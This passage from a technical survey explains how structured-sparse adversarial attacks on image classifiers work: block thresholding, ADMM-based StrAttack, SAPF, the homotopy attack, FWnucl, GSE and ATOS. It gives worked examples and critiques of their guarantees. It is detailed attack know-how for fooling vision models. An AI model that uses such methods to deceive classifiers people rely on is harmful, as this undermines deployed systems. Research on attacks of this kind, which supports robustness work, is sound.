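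where $\Omega$ is the penalty. The attacker first takes an ordinary gradient step to $c$, then looks for a nearby point with a lower penalty. The map from $c$ to the best $y$ is the proximal operator of $t\,\Omega$. When the blocks are disjoint, the problem splits into one small problem per block, so from here on $c$ and $y$ refer to a single block.

For the group lasso, $\Omega(y)=\lVert y\rVert$. Among all vectors of a given length $r$, the closest to $c$ points in the same direction as $c$, at a distance of $|r-\lVert c\rVert|$. Only the length remains to be chosen, by minimising $\tfrac12(r-\lVert c\rVert)^2+t\,r$ over $r\ge0$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $r=\lVert c\rVert-t$, or $r=0$ if that is negative. The rule, known as block soft thresholding, is therefore

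$$y=\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{t}{\lVert c\rVert}\right)c .$$

With the exact count, a block costs 0 if it is empty and $t$ otherwise. Deleting the block gives a total of $\tfrac12\lVert c\rVert^2$. If the attacker keeps any of it, the best choice is $y=c$, because the price is the same however large the block is, and the total is $t$. Comparing the two totals gives block hard thresholding:

$$y=\begin{cases}c & \text{if } \lVert c\rVert>\sqrt{2t},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

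The table uses three blocks with norms 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and $t=0.3$. It also shows the power-1/2 penalty applied to three single values of the same sizes. For this penalty, Sadiku and colleagues use a formula that sets a value to zero unless it exceeds $\tfrac32t^{2/3}$.

| Penalty | Smallest norm or value that survives | 0.9 becomes | 0.4 becomes | 0.1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group lasso | just above 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
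| Power 1/2 (single values) | just above 0.67 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact count | just above 0.77 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Soft thresholding leaves two blocks, both weaker than before. Removing the middle block as well would require $t$ to be at least 0.4, which would shrink the strongest block's norm to 0.5 or less. Hard thresholding keeps the strongest block intact, but its cutoff is abrupt, so it removes a block with norm 0.77 and leaves one with norm 0.78 unchanged. An empty block can become active only if a single gradient step takes it past the threshold, so hard thresholding can miss blocks that would have become useful gradually.

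The nuclear norm has a similar soft step, which subtracts $t$ from each singular value and sets any negative result to zero. With $t=0.3$, a block with singular values 0.8 and 0.2 keeps only its main pattern, whose singular value falls to 0.5.

Pixel limits alter the hard rule. If $\Pi(c)$ is the block after clipping to the permitted range, Zhu and colleagues prove that the attacker should keep $\Pi(c)$ when

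$$\lVert c\rVert^2-\lVert\Pi(c)-c\rVert^2>2t,$$

and delete the block otherwise. Suppose a block's only change is 0.9 in a channel value that can rise by just 0.4. Clipping moves it by 0.5, and $0.81-0.25=0.56$ is less than 0.6, so the rule deletes a block that it would have kept without the limit.

### Penalty or cap?

A limit on the number of blocks is easy to enforce on a tentative perturbation when the blocks are disjoint. Deleting a block adds its squared norm to the squared error, so the closest perturbation with at most $k$ blocks keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms. In the example above with $k=2$, the blocks with norms 0.9 and 0.4 stay unchanged.

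Bach and colleagues explain that a penalty and a cap are essentially interchangeable when the loss and the penalty are both convex. Each solution of the capped problem solves the penalised problem for some $\lambda$, and vice versa, although no simple formula converts between the cap and $\lambda$. This equivalence can fail for attacks because neither a neural network's loss, as a function of the image, nor the block count is convex.

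As an invented example, suppose the lowest loss an attacker can reach is 10 with no changed blocks, 9 with one, 4 with two and 3 with three. Adding a penalty of $\lambda$ per block gives totals of $10$, $9+\lambda$, $4+2\lambda$ and $3+3\lambda$. One block beats none only if $\lambda<1$, and beats two only if $\lambda>5$, so no penalty makes one block the best choice. As $\lambda$ rises past 3, the best count drops from two to zero. Minimising the loss with a cap of one block gives the one-block solution directly.

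Zhu and colleagues describe similar jumps in practice, where a small decrease in $\lambda$ can suddenly raise the number of changed values. Their attack therefore limits how many additional values can be changed in each round.

Cutting a finished perturbation down to meet a cap works poorly. Zhong and Liu report that SparseFool and GreedyFool, two pixel-sparse attacks without a strict cap, perform drastically worse when their perturbations are projected onto a fixed number of pixels.

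Capping a convex substitute for the number of blocks does not cap the number itself. Kazemi and colleagues set a fixed upper limit on one such substitute, the group nuclear norm, which is a sum of block norms. A limit of 1 on such a sum permits one block of norm 1, but also a hundred blocks of norm 0.01. The same problem occurs with single values. Zhong and Liu cite work showing that attacks with a limited $\ell_1$ sum can find perturbations that are not sparse.

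### When blocks overlap

Overlapping windows remove the fixed grid's sensitivity to position, but each pixel then belongs to several blocks, which makes the block count ambiguous. In the 6×6 image used earlier, a 2×2 square in the middle could count as nine blocks, because it touches nine overlapping windows, or as one, because a single window covers it.

*Group-Sparse Model Selection* (Baldassarre, Bhan and colleagues, 2013) defines the count as the smallest number of blocks that together contain every non-zero entry. The square then counts as 1, and four pixels too far apart for any two to share a window count as 4. Zhong and Liu use the same definition for attacks.

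Enforcing a cap on this number is much harder than it is on a grid, because a block's value depends on which others the attacker has already chosen. For example, suppose four pixels in a row have squared changes of 2, 3, 3 and 2, and three windows cover pixels 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. The windows total 5, 6 and 5. If an attacker allowed two windows starts with the middle one, the second adds only 2 to the total, making 8, whereas the two outer windows together give 10.

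Baldassarre and colleagues prove that the general problem is equivalent to weighted maximum coverage, a standard NP-hard problem, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Fast exact methods exist for lists of blocks whose overlaps form no closed loops. *Discrete Optimization Methods for Group Model Selection in Compressed Sensing* (2019) calls such lists "loopless". Sliding windows on an image do form loops, because four neighbouring windows all overlap one another. However, the hardness proof concerns arbitrary lists of blocks, so it does not by itself show that the problem is hard for regular square windows.

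Zhong and Liu cap the number of windows they switch on, which avoids the search for the smallest cover. The smallest cover can never contain more windows than were switched on, so the cap still holds, but it may contain fewer if windows overlap. In their tests with 3×3 windows on CIFAR-10 and caps below five, the smallest cover averaged more than 95% of the number switched on, for both random and adversarial perturbations.

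*Adaptive Dimension Reduction for Overlapping Group Sparsity* (2026) notes that the group lasso's proximal operator has no closed form when blocks overlap, because the problem no longer splits into separate blocks. One window's rule may multiply a shared pixel by 0.67 while another's sets it to zero. Applying the rules one after another gives the exact answer if any two blocks are either disjoint or nested, with the smaller block first. Single values inside larger blocks meet this condition, so the penalty can favour few changes within few blocks. Overlapping sliding windows do not meet it. *Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity* (2011) handles general overlaps efficiently, but only after replacing each block's Euclidean norm with its largest absolute value.

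Even an exact solution may not have the intended shape. The overlapping group lasso sets whole windows to zero, leaving the perturbation in the remaining pixels. In the row of four pixels, setting the middle window to zero leaves pixels 1 and 4, which share no window. The penalty also counts a change once for every window that contains it, so a change in pixel 2 is penalised twice as heavily as the same change in pixel 1. On an image, this favours changes near the edges unless the attacker adjusts the weights.

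The latent group lasso corrects both faults by splitting the perturbation into parts $v^g$, each confined to one window:

$$\min_{\{v^g\}}\ \sum_g\lVert v^g\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_g v^g=\delta,\qquad v^g=0\ \text{outside block } g.$$

A change in pixel 2 can now belong entirely to one window, and it receives the same penalty as a change in pixel 1. *Proximal methods for the latent group lasso penalty* (2012) describes the aim as a solution whose non-zero entries form a union of selected groups. Baldassarre and colleagues caution that convex penalties of this type can still select irrelevant groups.

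Xu and colleagues keep the ordinary overlapping penalty and give each window its own copy of the whole perturbation, with a constraint that all copies agree. They can then apply soft thresholding separately in each copy. The copies take a lot of memory. With 13×13 windows moved one pixel at a time, a 299×299 colour image would need 82,369 copies, or about 22 billion values if stored in full.

Overlap also made StrAttack's perturbations less sparse. With random target labels, the average number of changed values rose from 487 to 562 on CIFAR-10 and from 119 to 157 on MNIST, although the perturbations became slightly shorter. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower sparsity to pixels that at least two blocks control.

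The smoothed count needs no copies because its gradient at a pixel is a sum over the windows containing that pixel. Heshmati and colleagues use 16×16 windows moved two pixels at a time on ImageNet, so a pixel away from the edges belongs to 64 windows. Halving the step would raise this to 256 and increase the computation fourfold.

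## How do attacks search among blocks fixed in advance?

Besides thresholding a perturbation block by block, the attacker has to lower the classifier's loss, keep the changes small and keep pixel values in range. StrAttack, SAPF, the homotopy attack and FWnucl, which date from 2018 to 2022, combine these demands in different ways. Each needs a list of blocks before its search begins. Later attacks build on these four. GSE, for example, reuses some of their steps, and Sadiku and colleagues compared it with all of them.

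### Splitting the problem into copies

Xu and colleagues solve StrAttack's problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a general technique for objectives with several awkward terms. ADMM gives each term its own copy of the perturbation. In StrAttack, $z$ handles the loss, $\delta$ the squared length, $y$ the group lasso penalty and $w$ the pixel limits:

$$\min\ \mathcal{L}(x+z,t)+\gamma\lVert\delta\rVert^2+\tau\sum_g\lVert y_g\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta=z,\ \ y=z,\ \ w=z,$$

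with every entry of $w$ at most $\varepsilon$ in size and every pixel of $x+w$ between 0 and 1. The copies can disagree during the search. Three arrays of multipliers, $u$, $v$ and $s$, keep running totals of the disagreement, and a weight $\rho$ penalises whatever disagreement remains.

Each round begins by updating three of the copies separately:

$$\delta\leftarrow\frac{\rho}{\rho+2\gamma}\Big(z-\frac{u}{\rho}\Big),\qquad w\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\Big(z-\frac{s}{\rho}\Big),\qquad y_g\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{\tau}{\rho\lVert c_g\rVert}\Big)c_g,\quad c=z-\frac{v}{\rho}.$$

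The first update shrinks all entries by the same factor, the second clips them to the pixel limits, and the third applies block soft thresholding with threshold $\tau/\rho$.

The loss has no such formula, because it comes from a neural network. The attack therefore replaces it with its linear approximation at the current $z$ and adds a term, with weight $\eta$, that keeps the new $z$ close to the old one. The solution is a weighted average of the old $z$ and the three corrected copies, moved against the gradient:

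$$z\leftarrow\frac{\eta z+(\rho\delta+u)+(\rho w+s)+(\rho y+v)-\nabla\mathcal{L}(x+z,t)}{\eta+3\rho}.$$

(The formula in the paper's main text leaves out the updated copies by mistake, but the appendix includes them.) The round ends with the multipliers:

$$u\leftarrow u+\rho(\delta-z),\qquad v\leftarrow v+\rho(y-z),\qquad s\leftarrow s+\rho(w-z).$$

The multipliers allow a block with a small perturbation to stay in the attack. Xu and colleagues recommend $\rho=1$ and $\tau=2$, which gives a threshold of 2, but a whole perturbation on CIFAR-10 has an average norm of only about 0.35, so $y$ is initially zero in every block. Suppose the loss gradient keeps one block of $z$ at a norm of 0.05. The disagreement adds 0.05 to the norm of $v$ in that block each round, and after about 40 rounds $c_g$ exceeds the threshold and the block appears in $y$. The growing multiplier also pulls $z$ towards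 zero, so a block on which the loss gradient is weak disappears before $c_g$ reaches the threshold.

The weight $\eta$ starts at 5 and grows with the square root of the round number. The formula divides the gradient by 8 in the first round and by 53 in the hundredth, so the steps get shorter as the search goes on.

When blocks overlap, each block has its own copy of $y$, and the update of $z$ averages over all the copies. With $B$ blocks, the denominator of this update becomes $\eta+(2+B)\rho$. Xu and colleagues use 3×3 blocks moved two pixels at a time on CIFAR-10, which gives 225 blocks if none may cross the image's edge. The update then divides the first gradient by 232 instead of 8, so overlap slows the search unless the attacker changes the other settings.

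The copies do not have to be stored in full, however. Outside its own block, where no penalty applies, a copy's multiplier reduces to $\rho$ times the last change in $z$, which is the same for every copy, so only the entries inside the blocks need separate storage. For 13×13 windows moved one pixel at a time on a 299×299 image, that is about 42 million values instead of 22 billion.

A refinement stage follows the main search. It sets the weakest 3% of the non-zero values to zero, drops the block penalty and solves

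$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,t)+\gamma\lVert\delta\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\delta_i=0\ \text{ for every } i \text{ in } S,$$

where $S$ contains all entries that are now zero. The pixel limits still apply. This problem needs only two copies, and the search starts from the perturbation already found. On the entries outside $S$, the loss step becomes

$$z\leftarrow\frac{\eta z+(\rho\delta+u)-\nabla\mathcal{L}(x+z,t)}{\eta+\rho}.$$

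Soft thresholding shrinks the perturbation even in the blocks it keeps, and without the block penalty the perturbation there can grow again. Xu and colleagues report that this refinement succeeded for 73% of perturbations. GSE ends with a similar stage that optimises only the pixels selected earlier.

### Switching values on and off

StrAttack's penalty does not let the attacker choose how many values to change. In 2020, Fan, Wu and colleagues, in *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization*, wrote that number into the problem. Their attack, SAPF, uses the split into magnitudes $p$ and a mask $m$. Its group-sparse version solves

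$$\min_{p,m}\ \lVert p\odot m\rVert^2+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}(x+p\odot m,\,t)+\lambda_2\sum_g\lVert m_g\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i m_i=k,\ \ m_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

The number $k$ fixes how many channel values the attack selects, but not how many blocks they occupy. The last term of the objective penalizes spreading them over many blocks. For a mask of zeros and ones, $\lVert m_g\rVert$ is the square root of the number of selected values in the block. Twelve values that fill one 2×2 colour block add $\sqrt{12}\approx3.5$ to the sum of these norms, while twelve values in twelve different blocks add 12. Since $k$ is fixed, the attack can lower the sum only by concentrating its selections.

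Choosing the mask directly would be a combinatorial search. Fan and colleagues instead describe the set of valid masks as the overlap of two simple shapes, a box and a sphere:

$$\{0,1\}^N=[0,1]^N\cap\Big\{m:\ \big\lVert m-\tfrac12\big\rVert^2=\tfrac N4\Big\}.$$

Inside the box, no entry is more than $\tfrac12$ from the centre, so the squared distances can add up to $N/4$ only if every entry is 0 or 1. The two descriptions are therefore equivalent, although intermediate masks can contain fractions.

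ADMM again provides the copies, with $Y_1$ in the box and $Y_2$ on the sphere. To update $Y_1$, the attack clips each entry to lie between 0 and 1. To update $Y_2$, it moves a point $a$, which is $m$ plus a multiplier term, straight out from the centre to the sphere:

$$Y_2\leftarrow\tfrac12+\frac{\sqrt N}{2}\cdot\frac{a-\frac12}{\lVert a-\frac12\rVert}.$$

For a mask with two entries, 0.9 and 0.2, and multipliers of zero, the sphere step gives about 1.07 and 0.08. Clipping these values would give 1 and 0.08, which is close to a valid mask.

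The mask has no closed-form update because it also affects the loss. SAPF therefore takes gradient steps on $m$, penalizing any difference from $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ and any total other than $k$. It alternates these with gradient steps on $p$ while the mask stays fixed.

By the chain rule, the loss gradient with respect to $m_i$ is $p_i$ times the gradient with respect to the corresponding channel value. The gradient with respect to $p_i$ contains a factor $m_i$, so $p_i$ stops changing once $m_i$ reaches zero. The starting point therefore matters. Fan and colleagues start with every mask entry at 1 and every magnitude at 0, to give all pixels a fair chance. The first steps on $p$ then amount to a dense attack, and the mask has to select from the resulting perturbation.

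### Lowering the price of a block

The homotopy attack by Zhu and colleagues optimises a single perturbation and penalises the exact number of perturbed blocks. Its inner solver is Li and Lin's accelerated proximal gradient method for non-convex problems. Before each gradient step and block hard thresholding, the solver extrapolates from the last two perturbations, so repeated movement in one direction speeds up.

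Extrapolation can overshoot on a neural network's uneven loss surface, so the solver accepts the accelerated step only if the objective falls far enough below a weighted average of its earlier values. If not, the solver also tries an ordinary step from the current perturbation and keeps the better result. The objective can rise temporarily because the comparison uses an average, so the method is called non-monotone. The solver estimates the step length from recent changes in the gradient and shortens it if the objective does not fall enough.

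The word "homotopy" refers to the gradual change of the weight $\lambda$, the price of each changed block. The attack begins with no perturbation and raises $\lambda$ until a single step leaves every block at zero. It then lowers $\lambda$ until a step changes something, and multiplies the result by a constant. The hard-thresholding rule determines where the first change occurs. A gradient step of length $1/L$ from zero gives block $g$ a norm of $\lVert\nabla_g\mathcal{L}\rVert/L$, so if the pixel limits do not interfere, the block survives when

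$$\lambda<\frac{\lVert\nabla_g\mathcal{L}\rVert^2}{2L}.$$

As the penalty weight $\lambda$ falls, the attack first perturbs the block with the largest gradient norm. GSE starts with a similar search for the largest weight that allows any perturbation.

The attack then runs the solver, lowers the weight $\lambda$ if the label has not changed, and continues from the current perturbation. It stops at the first success, so it does not need a final value of $\lambda$ in advance. When the penalty is on individual values, Zhu and colleagues limit the new changes in each stage by keeping only the largest entries.

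The attack also checks whether it fully uses the values it has already changed. If their average change is well below the permitted maximum $\varepsilon$, it temporarily allows fewer new values to change. It also takes extra gradient steps on the existing non-zero entries, giving the loss far more weight than the perturbation's size. These steps are meant to help the search escape a poor local minimum without spreading the perturbation.

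The extra controls matter more than the gradual change of weight. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, the full method changed an average of 2,889 channel values. Without the controls, it changed 16,343, more than the 13,582 changed by the same solver with an ordinary binary search for $\lambda$. On CIFAR-10, the gradual method without controls changed 223 values, fewer than the 283 with binary search, while the full method changed 168. All of these tests penalised individual values, so they do not show how much the controls help when the penalty is on blocks.

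### Superpixels as blocks

Zhu and colleagues' formula works for any partition of the image. According to Sadiku and colleagues, the group-sparse version uses superpixels, small regions of similar colour. SLIC, the algorithm that produces them, starts with cluster centres on a regular grid. It assigns each pixel to a nearby centre, measuring distance by both colour and position, then moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats these two steps. Superpixel borders tend to follow visible edges, so a superpixel is less likely than a square to contain both an object and its background.

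Zhu and colleagues report 80 groups for CIFAR-10 and 423 for ImageNet, or about 13 and 211 pixels per group. StrAttack's non-overlapping blocks contain 4 and 169 pixels.

Superpixels differ in size, but the block count penalizes each one equally. The entry condition above sums squared gradients over a region's pixels, so a large region can enter before a small one with stronger gradients per pixel. For example, if a 300-pixel region has an average squared gradient of 1 and a 100-pixel region has an average of 2, their totals are 300 and 200, so the larger region enters first. An attacker could counter this by making each region's penalty proportional to its area.

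SLIC also computes superpixels from the image alone, so they may not match what the classifier is most sensitive to, which could be a small part of one superpixel or a pattern that crosses a colour edge.

### Adding one block at a time

FWnucl limits the total group nuclear norm, the sum of all the blocks' singular values, to a radius $R$. The perturbations that satisfy this limit form a convex set called a ball. To stay inside it, Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2022), in *Minimally Distorted Structured Adversarial Attacks*, use the Frank–Wolfe method. Each step approximates the objective by a linear function, finds the point $q$ of the ball where that function is lowest, and moves part of the way there:

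$$\delta\leftarrow(1-\theta)\,\delta+\theta\,q,\qquad 0\le\theta\le1.$$

The new perturbation lies on the line segment between two points of a convex set, so it needs no projection back into the ball. A line search can choose $\theta$.

A linear function over a ball reaches its minimum at an extreme point, meaning a point that is not an average of two other points in the ball. For the group nuclear norm, every extreme point changes a single block, because a perturbation in two blocks is a weighted average of two perturbations with the same total norm, each confined to one block. By the same reasoning, the matrix within that block has only one non-zero singular value. For example, the 2×2 matrix with 0.5 in both diagonal cells and zeros elsewhere is not an extreme point, because it is the average of two matrices that each have a single 1 on the diagonal, and all three have a nuclear norm of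 1. A matrix with one non-zero singular value has rank one, so every row is a multiple of the same row.

To find the best extreme point, let $M_g$ be the gradient of the attack objective in block $g$, arranged as a matrix, and let $\sigma_1(M_g)$ be its largest singular value. For any candidate $q$ in the ball,

$$-\sum_g\langle q_g,M_g\rangle\ \le\ \sum_g\lVert q_g\rVert_*\,\sigma_1(M_g)\ \le\ R\,\max_g\sigma_1(M_g),$$

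where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm. The left-hand side is how far $q$ lowers the linear function, compared with no perturbation. To reach the upper limit, the attacker puts $-R\,u_1v_1^\top$ in the block with the largest $\sigma_1$ and zero elsewhere, where $u_1$ and $v_1$ are that block's leading singular vectors.

The published formula instead selects the block whose gradient has the largest nuclear norm. The same rule appears in the 2020 preprint by Kazemi and colleagues. Suppose block A has singular values 3 and 0, and block B has 2 and 2. The rule selects B because its singular values have the larger sum, but the rank-one pattern can use only one of them, so the linear function falls by $2R$ instead of $3R$. For blocks of $n\times n$ values, the decrease is always at least $1/n$ of the best possible, so the rule still gives a descent direction. However, this is not an exact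 Frank–Wolfe step, so results that assume exact steps do not automatically apply.

The method's perturbations are sparse because the search stops early. It starts at the original image and each step adds a pattern in one block, so ten steps can change at most ten blocks. But an ordinary Frank–Wolfe step multiplies the earlier patterns by $1-\theta$, so it cannot remove a block unless $\theta=1$. Ten further steps with $\theta=0.1$ would leave 35% of an earlier pattern, even if its block no longer helped the attack. A longer search can therefore lower the loss further while spreading the perturbation over more blocks.

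How the attacker treats colour also affects the result. In one version, Kazemi and colleagues make each colour channel a separate group, so a single step changes only one channel. They ignore the pixel range during the search and clip the final image, because it is difficult to find the best extreme point of the intersection of the ball and the pixel range. Clipping a rank-one pattern can raise its rank and weaken the attack.

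### Settings, guarantees and cost

| Attack | Main settings chosen by hand | Theoretical support | Work in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrAttack | Block size and spacing; weights on the loss, length and blocks; ADMM weights | Cited results for linearised ADMM on non-convex problems | One gradient and one norm per block |
| SAPF | Blocks; number of changed values; block weight; ADMM weights and step sizes | No guarantee | One gradient for each step on $p$ or $m$ |
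| Homotopy attack | Superpixels; maximum change; rate at which $\lambda$ falls; limit on new changes | Convergence to a critical point for fixed $\lambda$, under smoothness conditions | One or two gradients, thresholding, and trial steps to set the step length |
| FWnucl | Blocks; radius $R$; number of steps | General Frank–Wolfe theory, for exact steps without the final clipping | One gradient and singular values for the blocks |

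None of the guarantees ensures that the attack will succeed. For the homotopy attack, a critical point is one where no very small change lowers the objective. An unaltered image is always a critical point, even if a larger perturbation could easily fool the classifier, because a tiny change to an untouched block adds $\lambda$ to the penalty but can reduce the loss only slightly. The guarantee also covers only the inner solver, not the changing weight or the limit on new entries.

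FWnucl's guarantees are similarly limited. Kazemi and colleagues cite work showing fast convergence on polytopes, which have flat faces, and on strongly convex sets, which are curved everywhere, but they note in their 2020 preprint that the nuclear-norm ball is neither. For StrAttack, Xu and colleagues rely on a convergence proof from earlier work and do not show that a particular classifier meets the proof's conditions.

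Reports disagree on how reliably SAPF works in practice. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that its inexact updates rule out a theoretical guarantee of convergence, but say that it always converged in their experiments. Zhu and colleagues describe both SAPF and StrAttack as slow and sometimes unstable, especially when the perturbation must be very sparse. Sadiku and colleagues could not reproduce SAPF's ImageNet results because numbers in the ADMM update grew too large for the computer to represent.

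An attack's running time depends on how many gradients it computes as well as how long each step takes. SAPF's published settings allow up to six values of the weight $\lambda_1$ and ten rounds for each, with 2,000 steps on the magnitudes and 2,000 on the mask per round. One image can therefore require 240,000 gradient calculations, although the search stops at the first $\lambda_1$ that succeeds. The homotopy attack ran faster than SAPF in tests by Zhu and colleagues, who attribute this to its not restarting for each new weight. Sadiku and colleagues found the homotopy attack slower than SAPF, and their version could not process several images in parallel.

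The rule for choosing a block also affects how much computation FWnucl needs. Kazemi and colleagues say Frank–Wolfe has an advantage over methods that project back into the ball, because finding a matrix's largest singular value takes less computation than finding all of them. But their published selection rule needs the sum of all the singular values in every block. The exact rule needs only the largest one in each block, so it would take less computation and be more effective at each step.

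## How do attacks let the regions form anywhere in the image?

StrAttack, SAPF, the homotopy attack and FWnucl choose from a fixed list of blocks. When a block border cuts through a vulnerable region, they treat it as several weaker regions. Suppose the useful part of a perturbation fills a square and has norm 1, and block soft thresholding subtracts 0.6 from the norm of every block. If the square lies inside one block, its norm falls to 0.4. If borders cut it into quarters with norm 0.5 each, thresholding sets all four to zero. On the grid of 13×13-pixel blocks that Xu and colleagues use for ImageNet, borders cut 71% of randomly placed 7×7 squares.

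Fixing a shape in advance is even more restrictive. *XSPA* (2026), an attack on models that combine images and text, confines its changes to an X. Overlapping groups can also impose a shape. *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011) describes a set of groups that allows only rectangular patterns. With those groups, a perturbation that reached two sensitive spots in opposite corners of an image would have to cover the whole rectangle between them.

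GSE and ATOS can both change several regions of any shape. GSE starts from single pixels and makes it easier to change their neighbours. ATOS, the attack by Heshmati and colleagues, penalises every overlapping window that contains a change, so scattered changes add more to the penalty than adjacent ones.

### How GSE grows a region

Sadiku and colleagues give each pixel its own penalty weight $\lambda_{ij}$, the same everywhere at the start. Each round of the first phase begins with a gradient step of length $h$ on

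$$f(\delta)=\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,t)+\mu\lVert\delta\rVert_2 .$$

The attack then applies the proximal step for the power-1/2 penalty, with a threshold of $\tfrac32(h\lambda_{ij})^{2/3}$ for each channel value. Next, it takes a momentum step that extrapolates from the last two results, as in the homotopy attack.

Next, GSE marks every changed pixel with a 1 and all others with a 0, and blurs this mask with a small Gaussian kernel. The blurred value $b_{ij}$ is a weighted average of the mask around pixel $(i,j)$. It is positive if any changed pixel lies within the kernel's reach and zero otherwise. The round ends by updating the weights:

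$$\lambda_{ij}\leftarrow\begin{cases}\lambda_{ij}/(1+b_{ij}) & \text{if } b_{ij}>0,\\ \lambda_{ij}/q & \text{if } b_{ij}=0,\end{cases}\qquad 0<q\le1.$$

If a pixel's blurred value stays at 0.5, its weight is divided by 1.5 in each round and falls to 0.30 of its starting value after three rounds. With $q=0.9$, the weight of a distant pixel rises to 1.37 times its starting value over the same rounds. Because the threshold depends on the weight to the power 2/3, it falls to 44% of its original level near the changed pixels and rises to 123% far away. A new change near the region therefore needs only about a third of the strength it would need elsewhere.

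This rule favours dense clusters over isolated pixels. For example, a 3×3 kernel might have weights of 4/16 in the centre, 2/16 at the sides and 1/16 in the corners. A lone changed pixel then has a blurred value of 0.25, so the pixel's weight falls by 20% per round. A pixel in the middle of a fully changed 3×3 square has a blurred value of 1, so its weight halves. The mask does not record how large a change is, so a faint change encourages changes in neighbouring pixels as strongly as a large one.

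The result depends on where the first changes appear. GSE first finds the largest starting weight at which one step changes anything, then searches for a weight at which the attack succeeds. The first changes appear at the channel values with the largest gradients, which need not lie in the most sensitive region. Suppose one 4×4 colour block has a gradient of 3 at a single value and zero elsewhere, while another has a gradient of 1 at all 48 values. An attack that compares blocks would start in the second, whose gradient has a norm of 6.9 rather than 3, but GSE starts at the single strong value in the first.

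The largest gradients can also be unreliable, as *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports for ImageNet models trained to resist attacks. The pixel-sparse attack it introduces uses the gradient only to propose changes at random, then uses the loss to decide whether to keep them, a check that GSE's first phase lacks.

### Which pixels GSE selects

When the first phase ends, GSE selects every pixel whose weight is lower than at the start. This can include a pixel that never changed but was close to others that did. It can also leave out a pixel that changed only in the last few rounds, because its weight may already have risen too far.

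How late a region can form depends on $q$. On CIFAR-10, Sadiku and colleagues use 30 rounds and $q=0.25$. Each round a pixel spends out of reach of any change multiplies its weight by four, while a round within reach can at most halve it. A pixel that spends ten rounds out of reach and twenty within reach therefore ends, at best, at its starting weight, so GSE does not select it. On ImageNet, they use 50 rounds and $q=0.9$, and a pixel with a blurred value of 0.5 whenever it is within reach can spend 39 rounds out of reach and still be selected. Regions can therefore spread for longer under the ImageNet settings than under the CIFAR-10 settings, which favour regions that form early.

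A test on 1,000 ImageNet images supports the idea that the regions grow. When Sadiku and colleagues raised the number of first-phase rounds from 10 to 100, the average number of clusters fell from 16.3 to 4.36. The number of changed pixels stayed between 1,260 and 1,558 with no clear trend, so the regions became fewer and larger.

Sadiku and colleagues describe the first phase as a heuristic. The usual convergence results for proximal gradient methods assume a fixed objective, but GSE changes the weights after every round. The selected pixels may therefore not be the best ones, and another starting weight might lead to a smaller set.

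### Optimising within the selected pixels

The second phase keeps the selection fixed and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,t)+\mu\lVert\delta\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\delta=0\ \text{outside the selected pixels}.$$

In this phase, each round takes a gradient step, applies momentum and resets the perturbation to zero at all unselected pixels. Sadiku and colleagues run 200 rounds in total, with 150 in this phase on ImageNet and 170 on CIFAR-10.

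This phase makes the perturbation fainter, because the Euclidean length favours many small changes over the few large ones favoured by the power-1/2 penalty. The changes may spread to more of the selected pixels, but not beyond them.

The convergence proof covers only this second phase. Sadiku and colleagues show that resetting the unselected pixels gives the same sequence of perturbations as running accelerated gradient descent on the selected values alone. The sequences match because the gradient step and the momentum only add and scale entries, so fixing some at zero does not affect the others. The proof then relies on the standard convergence guarantee for the unconstrained method, which requires a smooth, convex objective. However, a neural network's loss is not convex, and the Euclidean length is not smooth at zero. The proof therefore shows that restricting the attack to selected pixels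 does not harm convergence, but it does not establish that the attack converges on a real classifier.

### How ATOS counts windows

ATOS stands for Attack Through Overlapping Sparsity. It has a single objective from the start:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,t)+\lambda_s\sum_g\Big(1-e^{-E_g/2\sigma^2}\Big)+\lambda_\infty\,r_\infty(\delta),\qquad E_g=\lVert\delta_g\rVert^2 .$$

The sum runs over all positions of a sliding window, and $E_g$ is the energy of the changes inside window $g$. The last term limits the largest change. On CIFAR-10, Heshmati and colleagues use 4×4 windows moved one pixel at a time.

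The parameter $\sigma$ determines how closely the sum resembles a count. The table gives one window's contribution to the sum. An energy of 0.01 could come from changing a single channel value by 0.1.

| Energy of the window | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=0.1$ | $\sigma=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.39 | almost 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.39 |

As $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.01, the contributions of the first two windows become almost equal, although one has a hundred times the energy of the other.

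Lowering $\sigma$ in stages is a technique from signal processing. *Approximate Sparse Decomposition Based on Smoothed L0-Norm* (2008) explains that the search is more likely to get trapped in a local minimum when $\sigma$ is small, so each stage starts from the previous stage's solution. When ATOS does not limit the largest change, it starts with $\sigma$ at about 4.8 on CIFAR-10 and 9.7 on ImageNet, and halves it after every 200 gradient steps. By the tenth and last stage, $\sigma$ is about 0.009 on CIFAR-10 and 0.019 on ImageNet.

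These starting values of $\sigma$ are too small for Heshmati and colleagues' convexity theorem to cover changes of up to 1. On CIFAR-10, a channel value shares a window with up to 147 values, including itself, so the theorem requires $\sigma\ge\sqrt{147}\approx12.1$. With $\sigma=4.8$, the theorem guarantees convexity only while no change exceeds about 0.40. Heshmati and colleagues accept the smaller starting value because a large $\sigma$ slows the search.

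### Why overlap favours compact regions

On ImageNet, ATOS uses 16×16 windows placed two pixels apart. Two adjacent changed pixels together touch 64 or 72 windows, depending on how they line up with the steps, while two pixels far apart touch 128. Extending an existing region therefore adds less to the total penalty than starting a new one, and no fixed border cuts through the region.

The gradient shows how this works during the search. For a channel value $\delta_j$, the gradient of the smoothed count is

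$$\frac{\delta_j}{\sigma^2}\sum_{g\ni j}e^{-E_g/2\sigma^2},$$

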